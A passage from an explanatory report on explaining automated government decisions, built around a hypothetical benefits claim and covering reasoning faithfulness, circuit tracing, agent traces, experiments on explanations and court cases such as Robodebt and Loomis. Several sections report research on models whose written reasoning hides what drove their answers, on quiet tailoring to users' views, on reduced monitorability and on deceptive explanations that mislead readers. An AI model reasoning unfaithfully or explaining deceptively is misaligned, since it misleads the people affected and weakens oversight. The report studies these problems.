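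Developers' own reports from later in 2026, which Davies and Bearman reviewed up to mid-October, show mixed results. Anthropic's scores still showed some unfaithful reasoning, though its more powerful models improved. Google DeepMind described the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative, but harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect problems by reading a model's reasoning, was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

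OpenAI also reported that Astra can complete many more tasks without written reasoning. The less a model relies on written reasoning to reach an answer, the more that reasoning can leave out about what determined the answer. Greater ability therefore does not guarantee better explanations and may make them worse.

Training can make a model's stated reasoning more faithful in particular cases. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which a model's reasoning left out the user's opinion before training, but afterward stated that the answer deferred to it. No single test would confirm a general improvement, though. Davies and Bearman explain that cue tests detect reasons that a model constructs for an answer it has already settled on, while altering or removing the reasoning shows whether the answer depended on it. They found that none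 of the three developers publishes results from a full set of such tests.

### Tracing features and circuits

The finding about 36 + 59 came from circuit tracing, which maps part of a model's computation instead of relying on the model's written account. According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers first intervened on components of a network to see what changed. This took a lot of computation, so many now use less demanding calculations that approximate the effect.

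*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) sets out one version of the method. Researchers build a replacement model that imitates parts of the network using a large collection of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. For one particular input, they draw a graph that runs from the words of the input through the active features to the output. Each link has the strength

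activity of the source feature × its weight on the target

Suppose a feature that responds to house moves has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 on the output "flag". It contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to that output. If the written reasons never mention house moves, the graph is evidence that those reasons are incomplete.

Several problems would have to be solved before this method could be used for a benefits letter. The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the real one. Someone also has to work out what each feature means. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes this step as labour-intensive and proposes that language models do it. That would save time, but the labels would then be model-generated explanations and would need testing like any others.

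Different analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same model. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a companion study by the same author that varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to switch off a component. Each choice was defensible, but the resulting claim about the model flipped in 73.2% of pairs of analyses. An agency's expert and a claimant's expert could therefore both follow good practice and still contradict each other.

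A case file is also much longer than an addition problem, which is one short line with one correct answer. The file may contain thousands of words, and the recommendation several hundred. Each graph covers a single output for a single input, so explaining the whole recommendation would take many graphs. An agency that rents a closed model cannot produce any, because circuit tracing needs access to the model's internals. The method is more promising for an auditor who has that access and a narrow question, such as whether a feature for nationality affects recommendations. For one claimant, deleting a fact from the file and running the model again is easier and gives a more direct answer.

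### Agents that search, call tools and hand over work

An agent also uses information beyond the file that a caseworker gives it. The benefits agency might have one model search the databases, a second summarise the results and a third recommend whether to flag the claim. Every search result and summary is then a possible cause of the recommendation.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether it matters how information reaches a model. They wrote scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees and added material that revealed the user's political or ethical leanings. The material appeared with identical wording in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. The researchers ran each of the 5,100 samples three times on 15 models with public weights.

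When an answer matched the user's leanings, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the material came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Among all runs with such material, the share of answers that followed the user's leanings without a recorded decision was 3 to 21 points higher when it came from a tool. The reasoning also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the leaning from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it.

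Instructing the model to cite the source of everything it uses narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven models but widened it for four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded influence from the user's message increased, which is not an improvement.

These were questions of opinion, and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves instead of letting the models choose them, so the rates for benefit claims could be quite different. But the result is still a warning, because a real agent gets most of its information through tools. A search might return an old note that calls the claimant "uncooperative", and the note could influence the recommendation while the written reasons discuss only wages.

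A trace lists each of the agent's searches, tool results, model calls and hand-overs in order, so it would show that the agent had retrieved the note. For claim 48213, it could also show that the search returned December's wage record and that the summary reduced this to "income discrepancy of 250 euros", without the month. The claimant could then find the error without knowing anything about the models. But the trace would not show whether the discrepancy, the note or something else determined the recommendation.

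### Finding the step that mattered

Mahale asks what a provider would have to record so that somebody could later work out which step caused a decision. Mahale uses an artificial chain of four steps to show what can go wrong with the natural method of going back to one step, letting it choose again and seeing how the outcome changes. The second step retrieves a value of 0 or 1. The fourth step acts on a value that matches the retrieved one nine times out of ten and is the opposite otherwise. The first and third steps have no effect. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the value acted on.

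In Mahale's example, both values are 1, so the outcome is 1. The table shows the average change in the outcome when the choice at each step is made again.

| Step | Later steps make fresh random choices | Later steps keep their original random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Idle step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Idle step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Action | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When steps are repeated with fresh random choices, the idle step at the start appears as important as the retrieval, because repeating the idle step also repeats the retrieval, which causes the change. Keeping the original random draws removes this false effect.

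Even then, a measured effect of zero does not prove that a step was harmless. When the action reverses the retrieved value, the two values always average 0.5, whatever the retrieval returned. The retrieval's measured effect is then exactly zero, even though it directly influences the outcome. This happens in about one run in ten.

From this analysis, Mahale derived a specification in September 2026 with twelve requirements and four levels:

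| Level | What the record allows | What it has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitoring the system as a whole | The documentation and logs that the EU AI Act requires, in whatever detail the provider chooses |
| L1 | Reconstructing the steps in order | The identity, type, inputs and outputs of each step, and a recorded rule without a model call that produces the decision |
| L2 | Rerunning one step with the others' randomness fixed | The source of each random draw, the probabilities behind it, the software and hardware, the tools that are safe to rerun, and the outside data as they stood |
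| L3 | Defending the result in a dispute | Logs kept as long as the technical documentation, a named holder for every part, and effects reported with their direction and the cases left out |

Level L2 is the important step because it is the only level at which anyone can test what caused the decision. Recording the source of the random draws takes no extra effort if engineers plan for it, but they cannot add it afterwards. Storing the probabilities behind every piece of generated text is the most demanding requirement. Rerunning tools also requires care, because repeating a step that suspends a payment would suspend it again.

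Nobody yet knows how much the specification would help. Mahale preregistered an experiment, fixing its hypotheses and analysis in advance. It would compare the steps that drove decisions with those that stand out in ordinary monitoring tools, for instance because they took longest or produced the most text. He published the plan without data because he had no access to a live regulated system. He checked the calculations only on artificial chains, and no provider has tried to meet the specification. An agency that rents its model would depend on the vendor for most of level L2.

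If the method works, it would identify a component, such as the wage search, so an appeals officer would know which record to check first. It would not establish that the record was wrong or that the decision was lawful.

### Keeping the model out of the decision

One of Mahale's L1 requirements, that a recorded rule produce the decision without a model call, avoids much of this difficulty because anyone can work out how the final step followed from its inputs. The benefits agency could return to its simple alternative, a rule that flags a claim when the declared income differs from the employer's record for the same month by more than 150 euros. A language model would extract the amounts and months from payslips and letters, ordinary code would apply the rule, and the model would draft a letter citing the records.

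For claim 48213, this design gives the right result if the model reads the months correctly, since both April figures are 1,400 euros. If the model misreads December as April, the code finds a mismatch of 250 euros and flags the claim. The explanation would then describe the rule correctly but rely on a false fact. But the claimant or a caseworker can check the extracted month against the payslip, which is far easier than investigating why a model recommended a flag.

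The model could also leave out a relevant document. Suppose the 250 euros were repaid travel costs, as in the earlier example, and the receipts were in the file. If the model chose which records to pass to the rule, it might omit the receipts, and every citation in the letter would still be accurate. A fixed database query that retrieves all income records would reduce this risk. So would a letter that lists the records used and asks the claimant what is missing.

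A model that drafts from records can still contradict them. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on sources they tended to contradict. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet produced reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. OpenAI's GPT-4o most often failed by departing from the source without mentioning this in its reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases. The test deliberately used material likely to provoke such conflicts, and a wage record rarely will. The agency can still avoid the risk for the facts that matter by using ordinary code to insert the amounts, months and rule into a template, leaving the model to draft only the text around them.

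A more ambitious version has the model translate a question into program code that computes the answer. As Young notes in *Lie to Me*, such reasoning is faithful by construction, but the method fails where nobody can express the question as code. Many benefit rules contain questions of that kind. Suppose a rule lets claimants report income late if they have "good cause", and one claimant's file contains a letter about a relative's illness. If the model reads the letter and enters "good cause: no", the fixed rule will then refuse the claim in a traceable way, but the model will have made the real decision. An official has to make that judgement and give the reasons for it, and the model should only find the relevant letters.

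## What experiments with people show

A letter that cites the right records protects a claimant only if somebody reads it and notices any errors. Researchers can test whether people notice errors by showing them a system's outputs, some of them wrong, with or without explanations. For officials and other users, an explanation succeeds if it helps them reject wrong outputs and keep right ones. Experiments on people affected by decisions have more often measured how much they trust the system than whether they can correct it.

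### Seeing the model's workings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model, the same type of formula as the benefits agency's. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two inputs or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded price for almost every flat, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

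The first experiment had 1,250 participants, all workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The last two flats they saw were a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overvalued both.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best, so they understood it better. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box followed theirs, although following it would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom flat, people who could see the weights corrected the model less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, produced the same results. On the two-bathroom flat, the size of people's corrections did not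 differ significantly in either experiment, possibly because that flat was not unusual enough.

Two further experiments point to a cause. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants also saw a note that a flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people with detail, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms.

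The caseworker on claim 48213 saw the probability and the three input values, without dates. Adding the weights might only have given the caseworker more to read. A warning that the two income figures came from different months would have identified the fault. The experiments can't confirm either point, because the participants were laypeople paid a flat fee of a few dollars and the fault in the experiments was in the model, not the data. An experienced caseworker might spot an odd claim more easily than they did, or might have stopped checking after the first few hundred claims.

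Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, got a more encouraging result with a task closer to government work. Participants decided 30 asylum and residence-permit cases based on Dutch immigration service procedures. They had no advice, advice from written rules they could inspect, or advice from an opaque machine-learning model that gave only its degree of certainty. Half of the suggestions were wrong. The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

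| Participants | No advice | Opaque model | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| With experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |

Participants who could see the rules made about one more correct decision than those who used the opaque model, while experienced participants made three or four more than inexperienced ones. Even experienced participants who could see the rules got nearly three cases wrong on average. Janssen and colleagues recommend that more than one person check such decisions.

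The comparison has several weaknesses. Most participants were master's students, and those "with experience" included international students who had once applied for a visa. The rules and the model also erred for different reasons. The rules failed, for example, on exceptions nobody had written down, while the model had learned from faulty data, so some of the difference between them may come from the kind of mistake rather than from whether people could see how the system worked. Advice that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question carries no information by itself, so any real gain must have come from what accompanied it, such as the rules, or from people thinking harder.

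One likely reason the two sets of experiments conflict is that readers can check some explanations but not others. A reader can compare a rule about income with the income in the file. A weight of $350,000 per bathroom is easy to read, but a layperson has nothing to check it against.

### Officials who already have a view

Officials usually come to a case with an opinion. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested how this influences the effect of explanations, using 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended a place that either fitted or contradicted what police experience would suggest. By design, a random half of the officers in each scenario also saw a short reason for the recommendation, such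 as that robbers often flee by motorway.

Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Trust was 0.38 points higher when the recommendation fitted their professional judgement. The explanation made a difference of only 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval excludes a gain of more than about 0.4 points. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

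This is one of the few experiments with serving officials, though only about three in ten of those invited were in the sample. It found that giving a short reason did little to change officers' trust, but because the scenarios had no correct answer, it could not test whether the officers would have caught an error. Their reluctance to follow surprising advice is useful when the advice is wrong, but it also prevents a good system from correcting an official's mistaken hunch.

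In an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, which Selten and colleagues discuss, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They did not follow the prediction blindly, but they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened with both the algorithm and the expert. If caseworkers behave the same way, they will check flags least carefully for the claimants they already suspect, which can harm those claimants.

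Rejecting good advice is also a common error. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment tested advice, not explanations, but it supports limiting how often caseworkers reject correct flags in the benefits agency's trials, as well as counting the bad flags they catch.

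### Explanations from language models

Language models usually add supporting details to their answers unprompted. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how those details affect readers. They gave 308 US adults difficult yes-or-no trivia questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with a prepared response from an invented model called Theta. The responses varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and linked to sources. The explanations argued for the answer without claiming to describe how the model had reached it, so the experiment tested their persuasiveness rather than their faithfulness.

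| Shown with the model's answer | Participants correct when the model was right | Participants correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to adopt the model's answer, whether or not it was right. Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources cut the share of people who rejected a wrong answer from 31.8% to 23.1%, removing most of the sources' benefit in those cases.

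Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the Brazil question and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions deliberately, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap. The finding is also of little help to an agency, because a consistent explanation of a wrong answer is more dangerous and its text contains no sign of the error.

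Kim and colleagues cite a good deal of earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on AI systems even when the systems were wrong, including a smaller fact-checking experiment with language models. They describe the evidence on ways to prevent this as mixed. The percentages in their own experiment can't be assumed to hold for benefit claims. So few participants resisted a wrong answer because the experiment used questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot had answered correctly. A caseworker with the file open has far more information than a participant guessing the answer to a question about Brazil. The explanations were also specific to one system, since ChatGPT wrote them in the summer of 2024.

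### What explanations do for the people affected

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared two kinds of openness, access to an algorithm and an explanation of its decision. Participants read about either a refused visa application, where the official has little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where the official has more. The explanation had a stronger effect on trust than access did, and some of the added trust extended to the human decision-maker. But the effects varied between the scenarios, so a format that reassures visa applicants may be less reassuring to people suspected of fraud.

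*A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. Explanations again increased trust, but access to the algorithm also mattered, whereas it had hardly mattered in the original. The replication database kept by FORRT, a network for reproducible research, lists the outcome as "mixed". An agency has reason to expect an explanation to raise trust, but not to conclude that publishing the algorithm is pointless. Journalists and auditors can also use a published algorithm on behalf of claimants who will never read it.

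Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues tested explanations of recommendations that a police system gives to members of the public (*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, 2025). Explanations in any form increased trust and behaviour related to trust. An earlier abstract of the work, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), reports that having an explanation had a large effect, while the type of explanation made little difference. A second experiment, with 1,005 participants, added specific instructions for getting the result a person wanted, which had a "limited but real" effect on trust.

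Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to a government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. That would help an agency that wants the public's confidence, but it is worrying for claimants, because an uninformative letter could then increase trust nearly as much as an informative one.

Perceived fairness is harder to change. The systematic review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes an experiment in which Binns and colleagues asked 409 people in Britain about decisions on loans, promotion, car insurance, transport and frozen finances. When participants saw the same style of explanation repeatedly, the differences between the scenarios hid any effect of the explanation. Binns and colleagues concluded that there may be no best way to explain an algorithmic decision. The stakes apparently mattered more to people's sense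 of justice than the wording of the reasons.

### Why trust is a poor measure of success

Selten and colleagues used Grimmelikhuijsen's scale with the police. It measures whether people trust that the AI used the correct information, gave a correct recommendation, assessed the situation honestly and used all relevant information. Most of these are partly questions of fact. For claim 48213, the system did not use the correct information, so a letter that raised the claimant's score on this scale would have made the claimant more mistaken.

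Trust is a useful measure only if it rises more for right outputs than for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. With an explanation alone, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51, so the ratings were almost no help in telling them apart. With sources alone, the averages were 4.45 and 3.90. A satisfaction survey would have favoured the explanations, though people shown only sources were nearly twice as likely to avoid adopting the model's wrong answers.

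Explanations can also be written to mislead. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes a preregistered experiment in which 1,192 people rated true and false news headlines before and after a language model commented on them. In the deceptive conditions, the model labelled true headlines false and false ones true, either without reasons or with reasons it had been prompted to write. The deceptive systems that gave reasons were more convincing than honest ones. The experiment used GPT-3, which is long out of date, and tested news headlines rather than benefit decisions. But a claimant could be misled in a similar way without the agency intending it, if a language model flags the wrong claim and then writes fluent reasons for the flag.

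People's stated trust in a model may not match how they use it. In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the weights of the two-input model reported more confidence in it than people with the eight-input black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and the difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment.

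Trust is still worth measuring, alongside whether people can tell a right decision from a wrong one. People who distrust an agency may not claim money they are entitled to, or may ignore a request for a missing payslip.

### Feeling informed and being able to act

According to *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), both policy and design frameworks describe explainability as what enables people to contest decisions. The experiments on visas, fraud and policing measured people's trust and not whether anyone got a wrong decision reversed, so they do not test whether explainability has this effect.

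Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring whether explanations affect people's willingness to challenge a decision. They asked participants how likely they were to ask the model a follow-up question. When the model gave a wrong answer and nothing else, 65.3% said they were likely to. The figure was 27.6% when the wrong answer came with an explanation, and 47.1% when it came with sources alone. With sources alone, participants were less likely to follow up on right answers (34.4%) than on wrong ones, as an agency should want. An appeal takes much more effort than asking a chatbot another question, so the figures would certainly differ for claimants. Even so, they show how an explanation could leave people feeling better informed and less inclined to challenge a mistake.

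Contesting a decision also takes knowledge. Huang and Grote report an objection that interpreting algorithmic explanations correctly requires both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which laypeople cannot be expected to have. The objection is strongest against feature attributions, which mean little to a claimant who does not know the baseline. It is much weaker against a dated wage record, because the claimant needs no statistics to see that December is the wrong month. The claimant still has to know that April was the month in question and where to contest the decision.

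### What survey participants cannot show

Survey participants who read about an imaginary visa refusal have no travel history, payslips or memory of an application to check the refusal letter against. They can rate how the letter makes them feel, but they cannot find an error in it unless the researchers plant one and supply the facts that expose it. A real applicant already knows such facts, such as where they worked in December, so the surveys may underestimate what people could do with a good letter.

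In other respects they probably overestimate it. Kim and colleagues recruited people who had completed at least 100 online tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more, and excluded those who rushed or failed an attention check. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues required an approval rate above 97%. These are practised readers of instructions with nothing to lose. A claimant whose payment has stopped may be reading in a second language, worried about the rent, or afraid that an objection will bring more scrutiny. (Selten and colleagues, by contrast, kept inattentive officers in their sample, because officers at work are sometimes inattentive too.)

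Experiments also remove options that people have at work. Participants in the Dutch permit experiment had to grant or refuse every application and could not investigate further. Some found this so annoying that they quit. A caseworker who can call an employer may catch errors that those students missed, but only if their workload leaves time to do so.

The benefits agency could learn more by testing its own letters. It could send the current letter to half of its flagged claimants, chosen at random, and a new letter to the rest, then have a separate team check all of their claims against the source records to find which flags were wrong. The agency could then compare how many wrong flags each group got reversed. Counting appeals alone would not be enough, because a letter that produced fewer appeals might have satisfied people whose flags were right or discouraged people whose flags were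 wrong. The separate team should also correct any errors it finds, so that nobody loses money for the sake of the trial.

### Which formats have the best support

The evidence is strongest for showing sources, although it comes mainly from one experiment with trivia questions. But participants opened the links in only 22% to 28% of cases, and some wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. An agency should therefore print the evidence itself instead of a reference to it. For claim 48213, that means printing the declared income and the employer's figure side by side, each with its month.

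Whether to add a written explanation depends on how much overall accuracy matters compared with catching the model's errors. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and people respond as they did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. They would be right in about 713 cases with sources alone and about 771 with sources and an explanation. But among the 50 cases where the model was wrong, they would catch about 16 with sources alone and 12 with both. A public body that owes reasons to everyone cannot simply leave out the explanation, so it is better to keep it short and put the records first.

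Experiments give some support both to warning caseworkers about unusual cases and to asking for their judgement before showing them the score. Neither requires a new model. For warnings, someone has to decide in advance what counts as unusual, so the benefits agency would have had to think of mismatched months before they caused trouble. Asking for a judgement first catches more kinds of problem but takes longer, and an official who has already formed a view may dismiss a correct flag, as the police officers' preference for familiar advice suggests. The agency could ask for a first judgement only on claims where a payment is about to stop.

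Showing people the rules helped in the permit cases, but showing them the weights did not help in the experiment with flats, so an agency shouldn't assume that an interpretable model alone will help its staff find errors. The evidence for giving specific instructions on what to do next is weaker, because the police experiment measured only their effect on trust. Such instructions may still be worth including to help claimants seek recourse, whether or not they increase trust in the agency.

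## What court cases and inquiries found

Courts and public inquiries, unlike experiments, deal with people who lost money, jobs or liberty, and they can obtain documents that agencies would otherwise withhold. Their findings show what these people learned about the decisions against them and whether it was enough to contest those decisions.

### Reasons withheld or unavailable

In July 2011, the US state of Idaho notified adults with developmental disabilities that it was cutting their budgets for care outside institutions. The money came from Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, and about 3,600 people took part in the scheme. The budgets came from a simple calculation in which an assessor ticked boxes about a person's needs and a computer program added or subtracted a dollar amount for each answer. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the US District Court for the District of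 Idaho's ruling in K.W. v. Armstrong, gives the example of a woman whose budget started at $24,476.75. The program took off $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

The notice came with copies of the needs form and the calculation, but it did not explain why the budget was lower than the year before. Participants needed a comparison with the previous year's answers, but the state had in effect explained the budget by comparison with a fixed starting sum. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the failure to explain the cut violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because people could not prepare a defence without knowing the reason for it.

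The state's third draft of the notice failed too, because it let assessors tick a box for having "observed or verified" a change without saying how. If an assessor relied on someone else's comments to decide that a man could now dress himself, the man would not know whose comments to dispute. The judge suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with a written explanation whenever the assessor had relied on another source.

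The lawsuit also exposed problems that no individual notice would have revealed. The state had started with 3,512 past records to work out the dollar amounts, but its software could use only 733. State officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, but nobody had checked the actual number. Staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered by hand, but the state had since abolished that review.

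Appeals offered little protection. Part of the assessment relied on a copyrighted booklet, and a few points in it could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing, so they could not prove an error in it. Many also needed help to appeal, and almost 39% had no legal guardian or conservator.

In March 2016 the court found that the tool's unreliability and the appeal process both violated due process. It gave Idaho 90 days to file plans for testing the tool, letting participants use the booklet in appeals, defining the standard for a higher budget and making sure every participant had a competent helper. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the later settlement included a written standard, copies of the assessment scoring and clearer notices.

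From 2011 to 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many teachers partly on how much their students' test results had grown compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret from the teachers and even from the district. The district defined effectiveness by these scores and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

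Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) records that their expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than any teacher. The district did not check the scores. It told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual teacher's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. Each score depended on the others, so a teacher would have needed the data behind all of them to verify one.

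The court compared the teachers to air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed their urine samples, because neither group could repeat the test used against them. The court allowed the due process claim to go ahead but did not order SAS to reveal its method. It reasoned that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the agency should stop using it for such decisions and the company can keep its secret. The case never reached trial. The teachers' union AFT announced a settlement in which the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

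The Dutch government's SyRI system combined up to 17 categories of personal data to look for benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. According to the government, the model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total passed a threshold. A flag could stay in a register for two years. People did not know they had a score, and no law required officials to tell them they had been flagged.

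The Hague District Court (2020) was not shown the model behind SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud-detection system. The government described it as a simple decision tree but refused to disclose the indicators, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. That concern was a reasonable ground for withholding the indicators from the public, but not from the judges. The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify such a system. But it could not verify the government's description, judge whether the model discriminated, or see how people could defend themselves against being flagged. It ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

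### The secret score that a court allowed

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. Loomis could see the scores and 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including a count of 12 earlier arrests, but not how COMPAS weighed the answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the weighting as a trade secret.

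In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers in his report and argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. He had seen the same report as the sentencing judge, who also had independent reasons for the sentence.

The court ruled that in future the scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. Each report must also carry a warning that the weights are secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies raise questions about bias against minorities, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

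Checking that the answers are right does not show that COMPAS combined them properly, and the state and Loomis disagreed about how the tool used gender. Unlike the notes about unusual flats in the price experiments, the warnings are the same for every defendant, so they do not help a judge recognise when a particular score is wrong.

| | Idaho | Houston | SyRI | Loomis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people check their own data? | Yes, but they could not use the scoring booklet at hearings | Only in part | No | Answers about criminal history |
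| Could they see the weights? | Yes, as dollar amounts | No | No | No |
| What did the result do? | Set the budget | Served as grounds for dismissal | Marked people for possible investigation | Supported a decision that had other grounds |
| How did the court rule? | Due process violation | Due process claim could proceed | Legislation unlawful | Use allowed, with limits and warnings |

Loomis lost and the Houston teachers did not, largely because the scores played different roles in the decisions. The Houston district also argued that its score was only one factor, but the court rejected this because the district's policies made low scores a ground for dismissal. An agency relying on the Loomis ruling therefore needs evidence that its officials really decide on other grounds. The invented benefits agency would struggle to show this for claim 48213, which its caseworker dealt with in 40 seconds.

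### Faulty rules and data

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a method that was easy to understand. It looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported with their tax records. But entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, while the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. If a person did not supply payslips or other details, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

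A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The worker's annual income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The system would treat that average as the worker's income in every fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt. The worker does not owe this money, even though the calculation is easy to trace and reproduce.

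In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and it later agreed to refund the money it had collected this way. The main faults were in the scheme's logic and legality, so a more interpretable model would not have prevented them. A clear explanation could still have helped people object. Many casual workers would have seen the mistake at once if the government had written to them, "We divided your annual income by 26."

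A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. It recommended that affected people have a clear path to review, that departments explain on their websites in plain language how their automated processes work, and that independent experts be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department set out these recommendations in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (November 2024) and counted 46 Acts that authorise automated decisions, with inconsistent safeguards. By then, the government had committed only to considering a common legal framework and an auditing body.

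In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and, under a harsh rule, often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error or missing proof of payment. It also used a discriminatory risk model that counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

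Górski (2026) writes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that opaque risk tools contributed to the discrimination and that officials relied on the results because the "computer said so". Opacity explains only part of the harm, because under the all-or-nothing rule a parent who fully understood the risk model would still have faced the same demand for repayment. But the parent would have learned that the authority was using nationality to choose whom to investigate, which is strong evidence of discrimination.

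### What counts as an explanation

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice about credit scores clarify what people can demand under the GDPR. The first, the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, concerned a German credit agency that supplied scores to lenders. Górski explains that the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the body receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.

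The second ruling began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

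*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, reports that a company using automated credit assessment must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The Court added that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, a form of counterfactual explanation, could be appropriate.

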